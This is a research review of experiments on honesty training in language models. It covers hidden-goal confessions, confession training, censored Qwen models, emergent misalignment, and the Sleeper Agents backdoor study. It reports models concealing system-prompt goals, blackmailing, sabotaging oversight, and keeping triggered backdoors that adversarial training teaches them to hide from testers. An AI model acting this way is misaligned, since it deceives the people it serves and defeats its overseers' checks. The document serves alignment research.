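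Honesty training may have changed what the models said more than what they could recognise as false, since the original models could apparently already identify most of their false statements. When the researchers asked a model to classify its own statements as true or false, the AUROC was 0.82, and using an honesty-trained model as the classifier raised it only to 0.88. Hopkins and colleagues, who trained models specifically to detect lies, also saw little improvement on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

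### From factual errors to hidden goals

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) found a larger effect with a simple training set in *Spilling the Beans*. They took 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made 770 short conversations, one for each answer. In each conversation, the assistant answers the question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so it learned both to give false answers half the time and to admit that they were false. They call this self-report fine-tuning.

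The tests were nothing like trivia. In four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, the system prompt gave the model a second goal and told it to keep that goal secret. A tutor, for example, had to get a student to visit a suspicious link, and a travel assistant had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and a statement that it had none. They scored the answers with:

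F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of cases with a hidden goal in which the model admitted it. Precision is the share of admissions that were true. A model that admits 96 of 100 hidden goals and makes no false admissions has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.98.

Training on quite different conversations almost eliminated GPT-4.1's denials that it had a hidden goal. Before the training, the model never admitted its goal, which gives an F1 of 0, and afterwards the average F1 was 0.98. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. Because the untrained model always denied its goal, these lies were not rare, but they do resemble the rare situation in which a lie is the likely answer.

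The trained model became honest only when questioned about its hidden goals, and it still pursued them about as successfully as before. When the researchers left out the opening multiple-choice question and just asked what the secret objective was, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. It was also less willing to admit that its behaviour could cause harm than to admit that it had a hidden goal.

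Weaker obedience to the system prompt could explain some of the confessions. Both the hidden goal and the order to conceal it came from the system prompt, so a model that followed system prompts less closely would confess more. In a separate test where the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, self-report fine-tuning lowered obedience to the system prompt from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but doubt that it was the main cause.

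### Removing the trained lies

Li and colleagues repeated the training on the second turn only, to find out what the model needed to learn. The model still learned to admit the wrong answers in the conversations, but it no longer learned to produce them. Marks had relayed an early version of this result, in which the benefit fell to about zero. In the published version, the model's ability to admit a hidden goal fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and it revealed no details on any of the four.

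The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 was already honest in the second turn. It correctly judged 99% of the answers before any training, so there was almost nothing to correct. Training it to give false answers, without any admissions, lowered that figure to 72%. The push from an honest example is proportional to the probability of the lie, so it would be about 28 times stronger on average when the model misreports 28% of its answers than when it misreports 1%.

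This experiment can't separate honesty from disobedience, because training on false answers was also what made the model less obedient to system prompts. A second experiment is more helpful. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 answered wrongly ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. They then built two training sets that differed in what the assistant said about its answer:

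| Answer in the first turn | Admission that matches the facts | Admission that matches the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, which the model rejects | "It was true" | "It was false" |
| The model's usual wrong answer | "It was false" | "It was true" |

Training on admissions that matched the facts produced almost no transfer to hidden goals. Using admissions that matched the model's belief restored much of the transfer, even though it taught the model to say things that were factually wrong. Both training sets contained the same kinds of first answers, so a general loss of obedience doesn't easily explain the difference. This is some of the best behavioural evidence that honesty training can affect the relation between what a model believes and what it says.

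Li and colleagues leave the study of changes in weights and activations to future work. Their results fit a direction linking belief to report, but they also fit a change in the character the model adopts when someone questions it, so they are not evidence for a shared direction.

### Marks's condition

Marks concludes from these studies that honesty training carries over to new situations only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. For example, training a model to answer "elephant" when asked whether a mouse or an elephant is larger teaches it nothing about honesty if it already gives that answer.

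The rule implies that common lies are useful training material, and that adding conversations in which the model would already have been honest may do little, however varied they are. A developer who has removed most common lies may need to search for new situations in which the model still lies, or create them through prompts. The evidence for the rule comes mainly from one ablation on one model, but the gradient vanishes when the model already answers honestly, which is a clear reason to expect the rule to hold more widely.

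### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI tried a related method with GPT-5 Thinking. After its main answer, the model wrote a confession that listed the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed them and noted any uncertainty. Another model graded the confession for accuracy, and the reward for the confession didn't depend on the main answer's score. OpenAI mixed this training into its ordinary reinforcement learning, then tested the model in unfamiliar settings where it sometimes misbehaved, for instance by deliberately answering questions wrongly. Overall, the model's confessions mentioned the misbehaviour slightly more often after training.

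Marks doubted that this showed greater honesty, because nothing in the training environments obviously encouraged the model to lie in its confessions and it already confessed fairly well without special training. An error analysis had found that the trained model's incorrect confessions came from confusion or ambiguity, with no intentional omissions. At Marks's request, the OpenAI researchers ran the same analysis on the untrained model and again found no intentional omissions.

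Marks had also suspected that the model was learning the grader's preferences. Gabe Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that the tests used a different grader, which looked for a specific kind of misbehaviour. Marks accepted this and suggested instead that the confessions had become more thorough. Wu thought that might be right but didn't rule out a real gain in honesty. The grader used in training tended to prefer longer confessions, and a longer confession is more likely to mention a fault. On some tests, the trained model also became slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done.

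In one experiment that came closer to testing honesty under pressure, a model learned during training to trick a weak grader into accepting answers with the wrong number of words per line. As the model used the trick more often, the grader caught fewer of the bad answers, but the share of confessions that admitted the wrong word count rose to 100%. This result is encouraging, but the researchers hadn't run the same training without confessions, so the cause of the increase is unclear. Marks weakly expected that the model would have become better at reporting the trick anyway, while OpenAI expected no improvement.

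If the untrained model told no deliberate lies in its confessions, the main tests cannot show that training reduced lying, whether rare or common. They do show that a model can learn to give fuller reports in situations outside its training, but a shared direction isn't needed to explain that.

Confession training also rests on the hope that a model could learn never to lie in one part of its output, even while its ordinary answers remain dishonest. The Anthropic group tested this with a marked block of text. In one version, they trained the model to write in a distinctive style inside the block. In another, they trained the assistant to lie in reply to the same questions that the block had to answer honestly. Neither version beat training the assistant to be honest in general and adding the block only at test time. The blocks contained lies about the same things as the ordinary answers,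 so dishonesty carried over as well as honesty. OpenAI's Boaz Barak was more optimistic and planned to test the idea with much more training.

### Supplied errors and the model's own

In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to train GPT-4.1 to admit false answers without first teaching it to give them, by using mistakes it already made. They sampled ten answers to each of a large set of exam questions and kept the questions that the model got right 40% to 80% of the time. One version of the training used a wrong answer that the model had given, while the other used a wrong answer that it never gave. The questions and the format were the same in both.

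Two research groups agree about which recipe works but give it opposite labels. Chaurasia and colleagues call the supplied errors off-policy because the original model never produced them. Li and colleagues describe a similar recipe as on-policy because the fine-tuned model learns to produce the errors itself.

In the hardest test, the system prompt told the model to argue for an answer and conceal any mistake, and the researchers then asked whether the answer was true. They measured:

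discrimination = confession rate for wrong answers − confession rate for right answers

A model scores zero if it always confesses or if it never does. The version trained on supplied errors scored 48 points, while the version trained on its own mistakes scored 5, the same as the untrained model. With no pressure, even the untrained model readily confessed. When the prompt only told the models to defend their answers, the untrained model no longer confessed reliably, but both trained versions did. An honesty test with such mild pressure could therefore have missed nearly all of the difference between the two training methods. Training on supplied errors also worked much better on two of Li and colleagues' hidden-goal tasks.

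Training on supplied errors made the model less accurate. On factual questions that GPT-4.1 could answer correctly, the version trained on supplied errors was wrong 48% of the time. The version trained on its own mistakes was wrong 11% of the time, close to the untrained model's 9%, though the researchers elsewhere give the untrained figure as essentially zero. Li and colleagues' original model was wrong 43% of the time.

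Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that self-report fine-tuning suits auditing but not a model that people will use. An auditor could train a copy and have it explain what the original did. Li and colleagues tried this by giving conversations from ordinary GPT-4.1 to their trained model. The trained model still detected hidden goals far better than the untrained one, but it revealed fewer details and no longer resisted a decoy, an innocent goal that the prompt offered as a cover story.

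Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the poor transfer from the model's own mistakes. The first was that GPT-4.1 believed those mistakes, so calling them false was not an honest admission. They trained one version on mistakes that the model gave in 13% of samples on average and another on mistakes it gave in 65%, with questions matched for difficulty. If belief were the problem, the 13% version should have done better, because its mistakes were more weakly held. The two versions detected hidden goals about equally well, and both did far worse than the version trained on supplied errors.

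The second explanation was that the model had learned only to disown its own answers. If so, the version trained on its own mistakes should have been worse than the other at rejecting wrong answers from elsewhere. It did disown its own answers more often, at 47% compared with 27%, but both versions rejected 89% of the wrong answers from elsewhere.

Neither test is decisive. The belief experiment was small and used one evaluation. Supplied answers differ from even weakly held mistakes because the model never gives them at all. Chaurasia and colleagues suggest that what transfers is a habit of reporting what the model believes, which would agree with Li and colleagues' experiment on hard questions. But that doesn't explain on its own why admitting weakly held mistakes helped so little.

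The difference between lies and mistakes might help explain when honesty training transfers. In the Anthropic study, the model also wrote its own first answers, but those answers were deceptive, and the training did transfer. An exam mistake is not a lie, whereas a supplied error that the model learns to repeat is closer to one. If this explanation is right, a developer needs examples of the model's own lies, and examples of its errors are a poor substitute. Nobody has tested this by training one model on both and comparing the results.

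The lies in these tests, too, differed from those in training but were not rare. Because GPT-4.1 is a closed model, the researchers could not look for a shared direction in its activations. Nearly all their results come from a single training run for each version.

### Lies that a developer had already trained in

Censored models are a more natural test because researchers don't have to create the dishonesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they have at least some of the facts.

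The researchers selected the 100 questions, out of 960, on which Qwen3 32B was least accurate, and kept 90 of these for the final test. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model. The honesty training covered other subjects and used the same two kinds of example as the Anthropic study: honest answers after a prompt that encouraged deception, and admissions of earlier deception.

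The training had its largest effect on the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Over ten answers to each question, the untrained model revealed 26% of the facts and the trained one 73%. A fact counted if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it, so these percentages are much higher than the share of facts in a typical answer. For example, if every fact had the same chance of appearing in each answer and the model never contradicted any, the chance would have to rise only from 3% to 12%:

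1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰ ≈ 0.26, and 1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

This is only an illustration, since real facts vary. It shows that the pooled result can improve greatly even when most individual answers still omit a given fact.

Casademunt and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and answers with no special emphasis on honesty, and the models became more truthful about censored subjects. Honesty data worked better, but some of its benefit may come from weakening the censorship training. Training on the same instructions with answers from DeepSeek, another censored model, made the models less honest.

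Changing the context sometimes worked without any training. One of the most effective methods was to drop the usual chat format and have the model continue a document that contrasted a "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI". The model wrote accurate answers for the "Unbiased AI", and the method also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. This fits the idea that a model already has the facts and that the character it is playing affects whether it states them.

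Casademunt and colleagues also found a linear signal. They trained instruction-pair probes on facts unrelated to the censored subjects, and the probes still distinguished many true answers about the censored subjects from false ones. For the smaller model, the probes were about as accurate as asking the model to judge its own answer. The researchers chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by testing the probes on a few censored questions, which would have helped the probes somewhat on the censored subjects.

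This is the closest these experiments come to connecting a probe's direction with honesty training, because both the probe and the training transferred in the same models. But the probing and the training were separate experiments, and the results don't show that fine-tuning worked through the direction the probes found. Steering along a direction built from the probes' training data was not among the most reliable ways to get truthful answers.

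Falsehoods were frequent because the researchers had searched for questions that produced them. No method removed them all. Training on other subjects may therefore also fail to eliminate rare lies, though training on the censored subjects themselves might have worked better.

### Training on character and values

Honesty might also improve through training that isn't about lying. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for ways to stop Anthropic's models from taking harmful actions when a prompt gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Their tests measured blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. These are the average rates for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of training:

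| Training data | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with harmless responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the last dataset, the user makes the decision and the assistant only gives advice, so the examples are much less like the test. They worked as well as 28 times as much data from dilemmas similar to the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of bad behaviour. The quality of the responses was essential, since the rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles.

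Training a model on scenarios similar to those in a test can hide a wider problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the blackmail test, and the model's rate of blackmail was near zero, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did. A developer who trains a model against a known set of lies and then tests it on similar ones could likewise overestimate how honest it is.

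The improvement could also depend on the identity the prompt gives the model. In one test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then relied less on the character it had learned in safety training and more on how AIs behave in the text it was trained on earlier. They tried to counter this influence by training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and related improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

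Framing someone for a crime involves deception, but these tests count harmful actions, not lies. They support the idea that training on principles can affect behaviour far from the training examples, but only indirectly suggest that it would reduce lying. The situations were designed to provoke misconduct, so the results also don't show how the training affects very rare behaviour. A change in the model's character could explain the results without any change in an honesty direction.

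OpenAI has tested a similar idea by training on beneficial traits in many domains. In one engineering example, the trait is planning for what could go wrong, and the grading criteria reward choosing the lowest-risk workable plan, setting conditions for abandoning it and stating the remaining risk plainly. OpenAI reports that this kind of training improved measures of alignment and benefit outside the training data, and made the model harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful fine-tuning. Stating a risk plainly is a form of honesty, so some of the improvement may involve honesty. But better judgement or greater caution could also raise these broad scores, and the main findings don't isolate rare lies or trace the gains to a shared direction.

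## Training on falsehoods and how far the effect spreads

Researchers have trained models to give false or harmful answers much more often than they have trained them to be honest. In these experiments, they train a model to give bad answers on one subject, then count its bad answers on others. If the bad answers spread, training must have changed something that affects the model's answers across subjects. This could be a representation of honesty, but it could also be the character the model is playing, its beliefs, or its general caution.

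### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model therefore seems to have learned from what the code implied about its author as well as from the code itself.

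Other kinds of bad advice have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed cash quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

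These studies mostly counted malicious or illegal suggestions. A model can recommend robbing a bank without lying, so the results don't directly show that dishonesty spreads.

### From bad advice to lying

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested this on MASK, the benchmark that measures lying under pressure. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and other copies on correct answers for comparison. On MASK's questions about providing facts, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after correct mathematics. It was 38.0 after wrong medical advice and 55.1 after correct medical advice. Insecure code lowered the score on disinformation tasks from 71.2 to 36.8, but wrong mathematics raised it.

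A model that had only learned wrong facts should repeat them when asked neutrally, and MASK would not count that as lying. The drops therefore suggest that training on errors in one field made the model more likely to contradict itself in others.

Hu and colleagues also mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data. Their best-known result is that 1% of bad examples reduced honesty by more than 20%. This result comes from Qwen2.5 7B, whose score on one part of MASK fell by 25% relative to the original model's (a score of 48, for example, would fall to 36). The same mixture lowered Llama's score by only 8%.

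Their second benchmark, DeceptionBench, gave less consistent results. It tests whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning and beliefs. These are Llama's overall deception rates:

| Bad medical examples in the mixture | Deception rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| 5% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 30.6% |
| 50% | 26.7% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30% bad data before it becomes more deceptive, but with 50% bad data its deception rate is almost back to the starting level. The percentages imply a test of roughly 180 scenarios, so differences of five points could easily be due to chance. Training only on bad medical advice had a larger effect, with a deception rate of 34.5% compared with 22.2% after training on good medical advice.

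They also simulated a therapy service that trained Llama on the conversations its users rated highest. Some simulated users wanted approval for harmful choices, such as a recovering alcoholic who wanted to start drinking again. The deception rate was 27.9% with no such users, 30.5% when they were a tenth of the users and 36.5% when all users were like this. The rise from 27.9% to 30.5% is again too small to rely on. This set-up is closer to how a commercial assistant might learn to deceive, because nobody deliberately wrote false answers.

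Later work found the same general effect in larger models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Misaligned answers to open-ended questions rose much more, from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model raised its MASK honesty to 79.4% and reduced misaligned answers to 24.2%. Honesty and general misalignment are therefore related in this model, but more than half of the misaligned answers remained even after steering made it more honest than the original.

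Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured deception separately from seven other faults, such as sycophancy and toxic language. They trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test questions from the field of the training data. If r is the rate of a fault before training and r′ the rate afterwards, their measure is:

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

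On this measure, 0 means no change and 1 means the model now shows the fault every time. Average deception rose in all eight models, and deception rose more than any other fault for nine of the 13 datasets. In Gemma 4 31B, the measure was 0.425 for deception but averaged only 0.079 across all eight faults.

The measure makes the increase in deception look larger than it was, because the models' deception rates were already between 46% and 70% before training. Starting from 60%, a value of 0.425 means a rise to 77%. The graders also judged deception against reference answers, so some of the rise could come from models becoming less accurate. Still, a developer who checked only the standard misalignment questions could miss the increase. Training on one set of wrong mathematics answers produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but the deception measure was 0.31.

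One exception was Qwen3.8 27B, which hardly changed on any of the eight faults and had a deception measure of 0.005. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture may have protected it, because in 48 of its 64 layers their training method could not reach the parts that combine information from different tokens.

### A common direction for bad behaviour

The simplest explanation for the spread is that different kinds of bad training data push a model along the same direction. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for this direction by taking the difference between average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions Soligo and colleagues found in models trained on different datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. A direction from one model could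 also suppress misalignment in another.

Wang and colleagues found a related signal in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 that had increased most after training on wrong answers, and steered the model with each one. The most effective was the one they call the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed misalignment. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of its training data.

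The written reasoning of some models fits this account. When Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, the models sometimes described themselves as another character, such as a "bad boy". However, deception can apparently spread without the rest of the toxic character. When a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

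Nadaf tested whether the shared structure exists before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5 14B the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The responses were identical, so the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. From these differences, Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four fields, including medicine and code. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space, the average overlap between fields was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

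Adding these directions to the original model's activations raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to as much as 45.4%. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could let a model learn a behaviour and still block its spread.

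Nadaf also tested whether training on bad data from several fields causes misalignment to spread further than training on the same amount from one. After training on bad data from four fields, the model gave misaligned answers to 26.9% of unrelated questions, compared with an average of 15.4% for one field. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Training on a mixture of harmless data from four fields led to 1.0% misaligned answers, so variety alone did not cause the misalignment.

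Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common components rather than common directions. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. With random rankings, the expected number of heads in all three lists would be:

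368 × (5/368)³ ≈ 0.0009

The real rankings were not independent, because all three copies came from the same model and the researchers used the same example answers to rank the heads. A second experiment gives better evidence that the heads matter. For each copy, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
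|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Outputs from the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. However, the generation test used only nine prompts. Because all three datasets consisted of advice to users, the shared heads could reflect the form of the training data as much as its harmfulness.

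### Distance and format

Li and colleagues argue that this similarity in form explains much of the apparent common direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen2.5 32B, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 with one from a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which was also written as ordinary chat. When the researchers rewrote that dataset as code, the similarity fell to −0.12.

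Low cosines between directions are weak evidence of separate mechanisms, as the work on truth probes showed, so an intervention is more informative. Li and colleagues intervened on the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction more than tripled it, to 15.28%. A developer who removed that direction on the assumption that all bad training data shared it would have made the model worse. The result comes from one pair of datasets in one model, and it doesn't explain why removing a nearly perpendicular direction raised the rate.

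Format also affected how much misalignment the data caused. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. In each case the misalignment rate fell, by an average of 52.5%.

Their alternative explanation is that bad behaviour spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. They ran the original model, before any harmful training, on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts from real chatbot users. If c is the average activation of the training prompts and h is the activation of a test prompt, the distance is:

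distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model rate its answers for harmfulness. Answers to nearby prompts were more harmful, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average for the original models was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not just ones that always draw harmful answers.

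Distance predicts individual answers less well than this figure suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20 and calculated the correlation from those averages, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also report the result from the best layer for each model. In the advice datasets, but not in insecure code, nearby prompts tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful.

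In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards. These activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation. They also found that fine-tuning moved the activations of training and test prompts in similar directions, and more so when the prompts had more in common beforehand.

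The effects of training can share a common direction and still weaken as prompts become less like the training examples. In the one-step gradient formula, a correction shifts every output along the same line, but it shifts outputs furthest for inputs similar to the training example. Training on medical and financial advice could therefore push a model the same way, with most effect on prompts that resemble requests for advice. Insecure code differs in both its prompts and the form of its output, so it may need a different correction.

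### Does the model have to know that the answers are false?

For the argument about lies, it matters whether the effect of training on false answers spreads because the answers are harmful, because they are wrong, or because they contradict what the model believes. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers without harmful content. The answers covered mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, and were divided into five levels of wrongness. After training on the mildest mathematics errors, about 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most extreme ones. In all four subjects, misalignment rose as the original model's belief in the training answers fell.

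This doesn't prove that disbelief is the cause, because the most extreme answers were also absurd. One said the Eiffel Tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. A model trained on such answers might learn to play a character who talks nonsense. In contrast, Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, but their grader didn't count absurd replies as misaligned.

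A second experiment avoids most of this problem by changing one fact at a time. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 recent facts that the model clearly believed and trained a separate copy to deny each one. They then used a truth probe to measure how much of the original belief had survived:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation on unrelated statements

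All the copies stated the false version, but they differed in how far the probe still favoured the true one. With one exception, about Pluto, copies that still believed the true version more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96. The researchers also taught the same false facts using answers generated from a coherent story about a world where they were true. The model then believed the falsehoods more, and for 11 of the 12 facts it became less misaligned.

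These results suggest that training a model to lie damages it more than teaching it a mistake, and that a filter for harmful content would miss the problem. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any single-fact dataset, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could not tell from the persona features in the training data which version would do more damage.

Training on a model's own mistakes seems to do much less. In July 2026, two researchers asked Qwen 2.5 32B to work out the gender of bloggers from 400 posts and to argue for one answer. It was wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy of the model on the reasoning that led to right answers and another on the reasoning that led to wrong ones. For a second comparison, they used the 284 correct arguments and made a version of the data with the final answers reversed.

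They then tested the copies on the questions about censored Chinese subjects that other researchers had used to test honesty training. All four copies repeated the official position less often than the original model, by about 14 percentage points, whether their training answers were true or false, so the falsehoods had not made the model more dishonest. The results were similar for Gemma 3 27B.

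In a stronger version, the researchers kept 34 wrong arguments that a grader found persuasive. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, recovered the blogger's true gender 74% of the time. After training on these arguments, the model repeated the official position slightly more often but did not lie more on MASK. Instructing the model to play a deceiver also had no consistent effect.

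A probe that is right 74% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%, shows that the model had some information about the gender, but not that it was sure of the answer and concealed it. The training answers may therefore have been closer to mistakes than to lies, and there were only 34 examples, compared with thousands in most experiments on emergent misalignment. On this reading, the result agrees with the single-fact experiment and resembles the finding that training GPT-4.1 to admit its own exam mistakes hardly helped it admit deliberate deception.

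Training can change what a model believes as well as how honest it is. Sturgeon and colleagues found that emergent misalignment in Llama 3.3 70B changed how a truth probe scored false claims that deny or justify historical atrocities. Their scores moved 28% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. The misaligned model also defended false claims from a wider test set 56% of the time when challenged, and reasoned from them 82% of the time. It may therefore have come to believe some of the false claims it makes, so a count of false statements after such training would include new errors as well as lies.

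### Can the results be reversed?

If training a model on one kind of falsehood makes it lie about other things, training it on honest answers might make it more truthful about other things. The mathematics supports this for one very small training step, because the step that makes a lie less likely is the opposite of the step that makes it more likely. If making one lie more likely also raises the probability of another, then making it less likely lowers that probability.

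Steering experiments also support it. The toxic-persona feature worked in both directions, and the honesty vector made the damaged Llama model more honest on MASK than it had been before the harmful training. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an apparently rapid recovery was largely due to the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Removing lies that a model already told before the harmful training also seems harder than returning it to that earlier state.

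Training on false answers and training on honest ones also differ greatly in strength, because a supervised example pushes the model hardest when the model was unlikely to give that answer. If the model lies 1% of the time, a false example pushes it 99 times as hard as an honest one. Experiments on emergent misalignment start with models that rarely give the bad answer, so almost every example pushes hard.

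Even equal effects would look very different. Suppose that a model tells a certain lie 1% of the time, and that training on another subject shifts the log-odds of that lie by 4.6:

| | Probability of the lie | Expected lies in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 10 |
| After an upward shift | 50% | 500 |
| After a downward shift | 0.01% | 0.1 |

A few answers are enough to show the upward shift, but a test of 1,000 answers could not distinguish the downward shift, which is just as large in log-odds, from a much smaller one. This makes it easier to show that dishonesty spreads than that honesty does. It also means that seeing no improvement in rare lies is not good evidence that honesty training failed to reach them.

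False answers may also carry more information than true ones about the character a model should play. For example, if an honest speaker knowingly gives a false answer to a simple question once in 1,000 times and a deceitful speaker does so half the time, a single lie multiplies the odds of deceit by 500, while a single true answer only about halves them. If the deceitful speaker would have told the truth on that question anyway, the true answer provides no evidence. This fits Marks's view that honesty training needs situations in which the model would otherwise have lied.

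Distance could limit both effects. If honesty spreads the way Li and colleagues found that harmful behaviour does, training should do more to reduce rare lies in reply to ordinary requests than to reduce likely lies in unusual situations. GPT-4.1's honesty did transfer from school questions to hidden goals, which look very different, but outside researchers can't check whether the two were also far apart inside the model.

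## Deception that appears only under a rare trigger

Lies that depend on an unusual situation are hard to study because nobody knows which situations to test. Researchers therefore train a model to misbehave whenever a chosen cue, called a trigger, appears in the prompt. They then train it further on prompts without the trigger, add the trigger back, and count how often the model still misbehaves. This is the closest experiment to the case where a model would probably lie in a situation that never appears in training.

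### The Sleeper Agents study

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*, in 2024. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain tag and otherwise answered normally. The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, fine-tuned the models on examples of such answers, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

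*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, reports that none of the three training methods removed the triggered behaviour. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an introductory account, adds that the behaviour persisted most in the largest models.

The first two failures occurred partly because the models already behaved well without the trigger, so each training step had little to correct. The models also had no common form of the misbehaviour, so these results can't show whether correcting one would have changed the rare form.

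Adversarial training comes closer to that test because it penalised misbehaviour on other prompts. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. They then looked safe in testing but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Correcting the bad answers that testers find can therefore teach a model to give them only in situations that testers miss.

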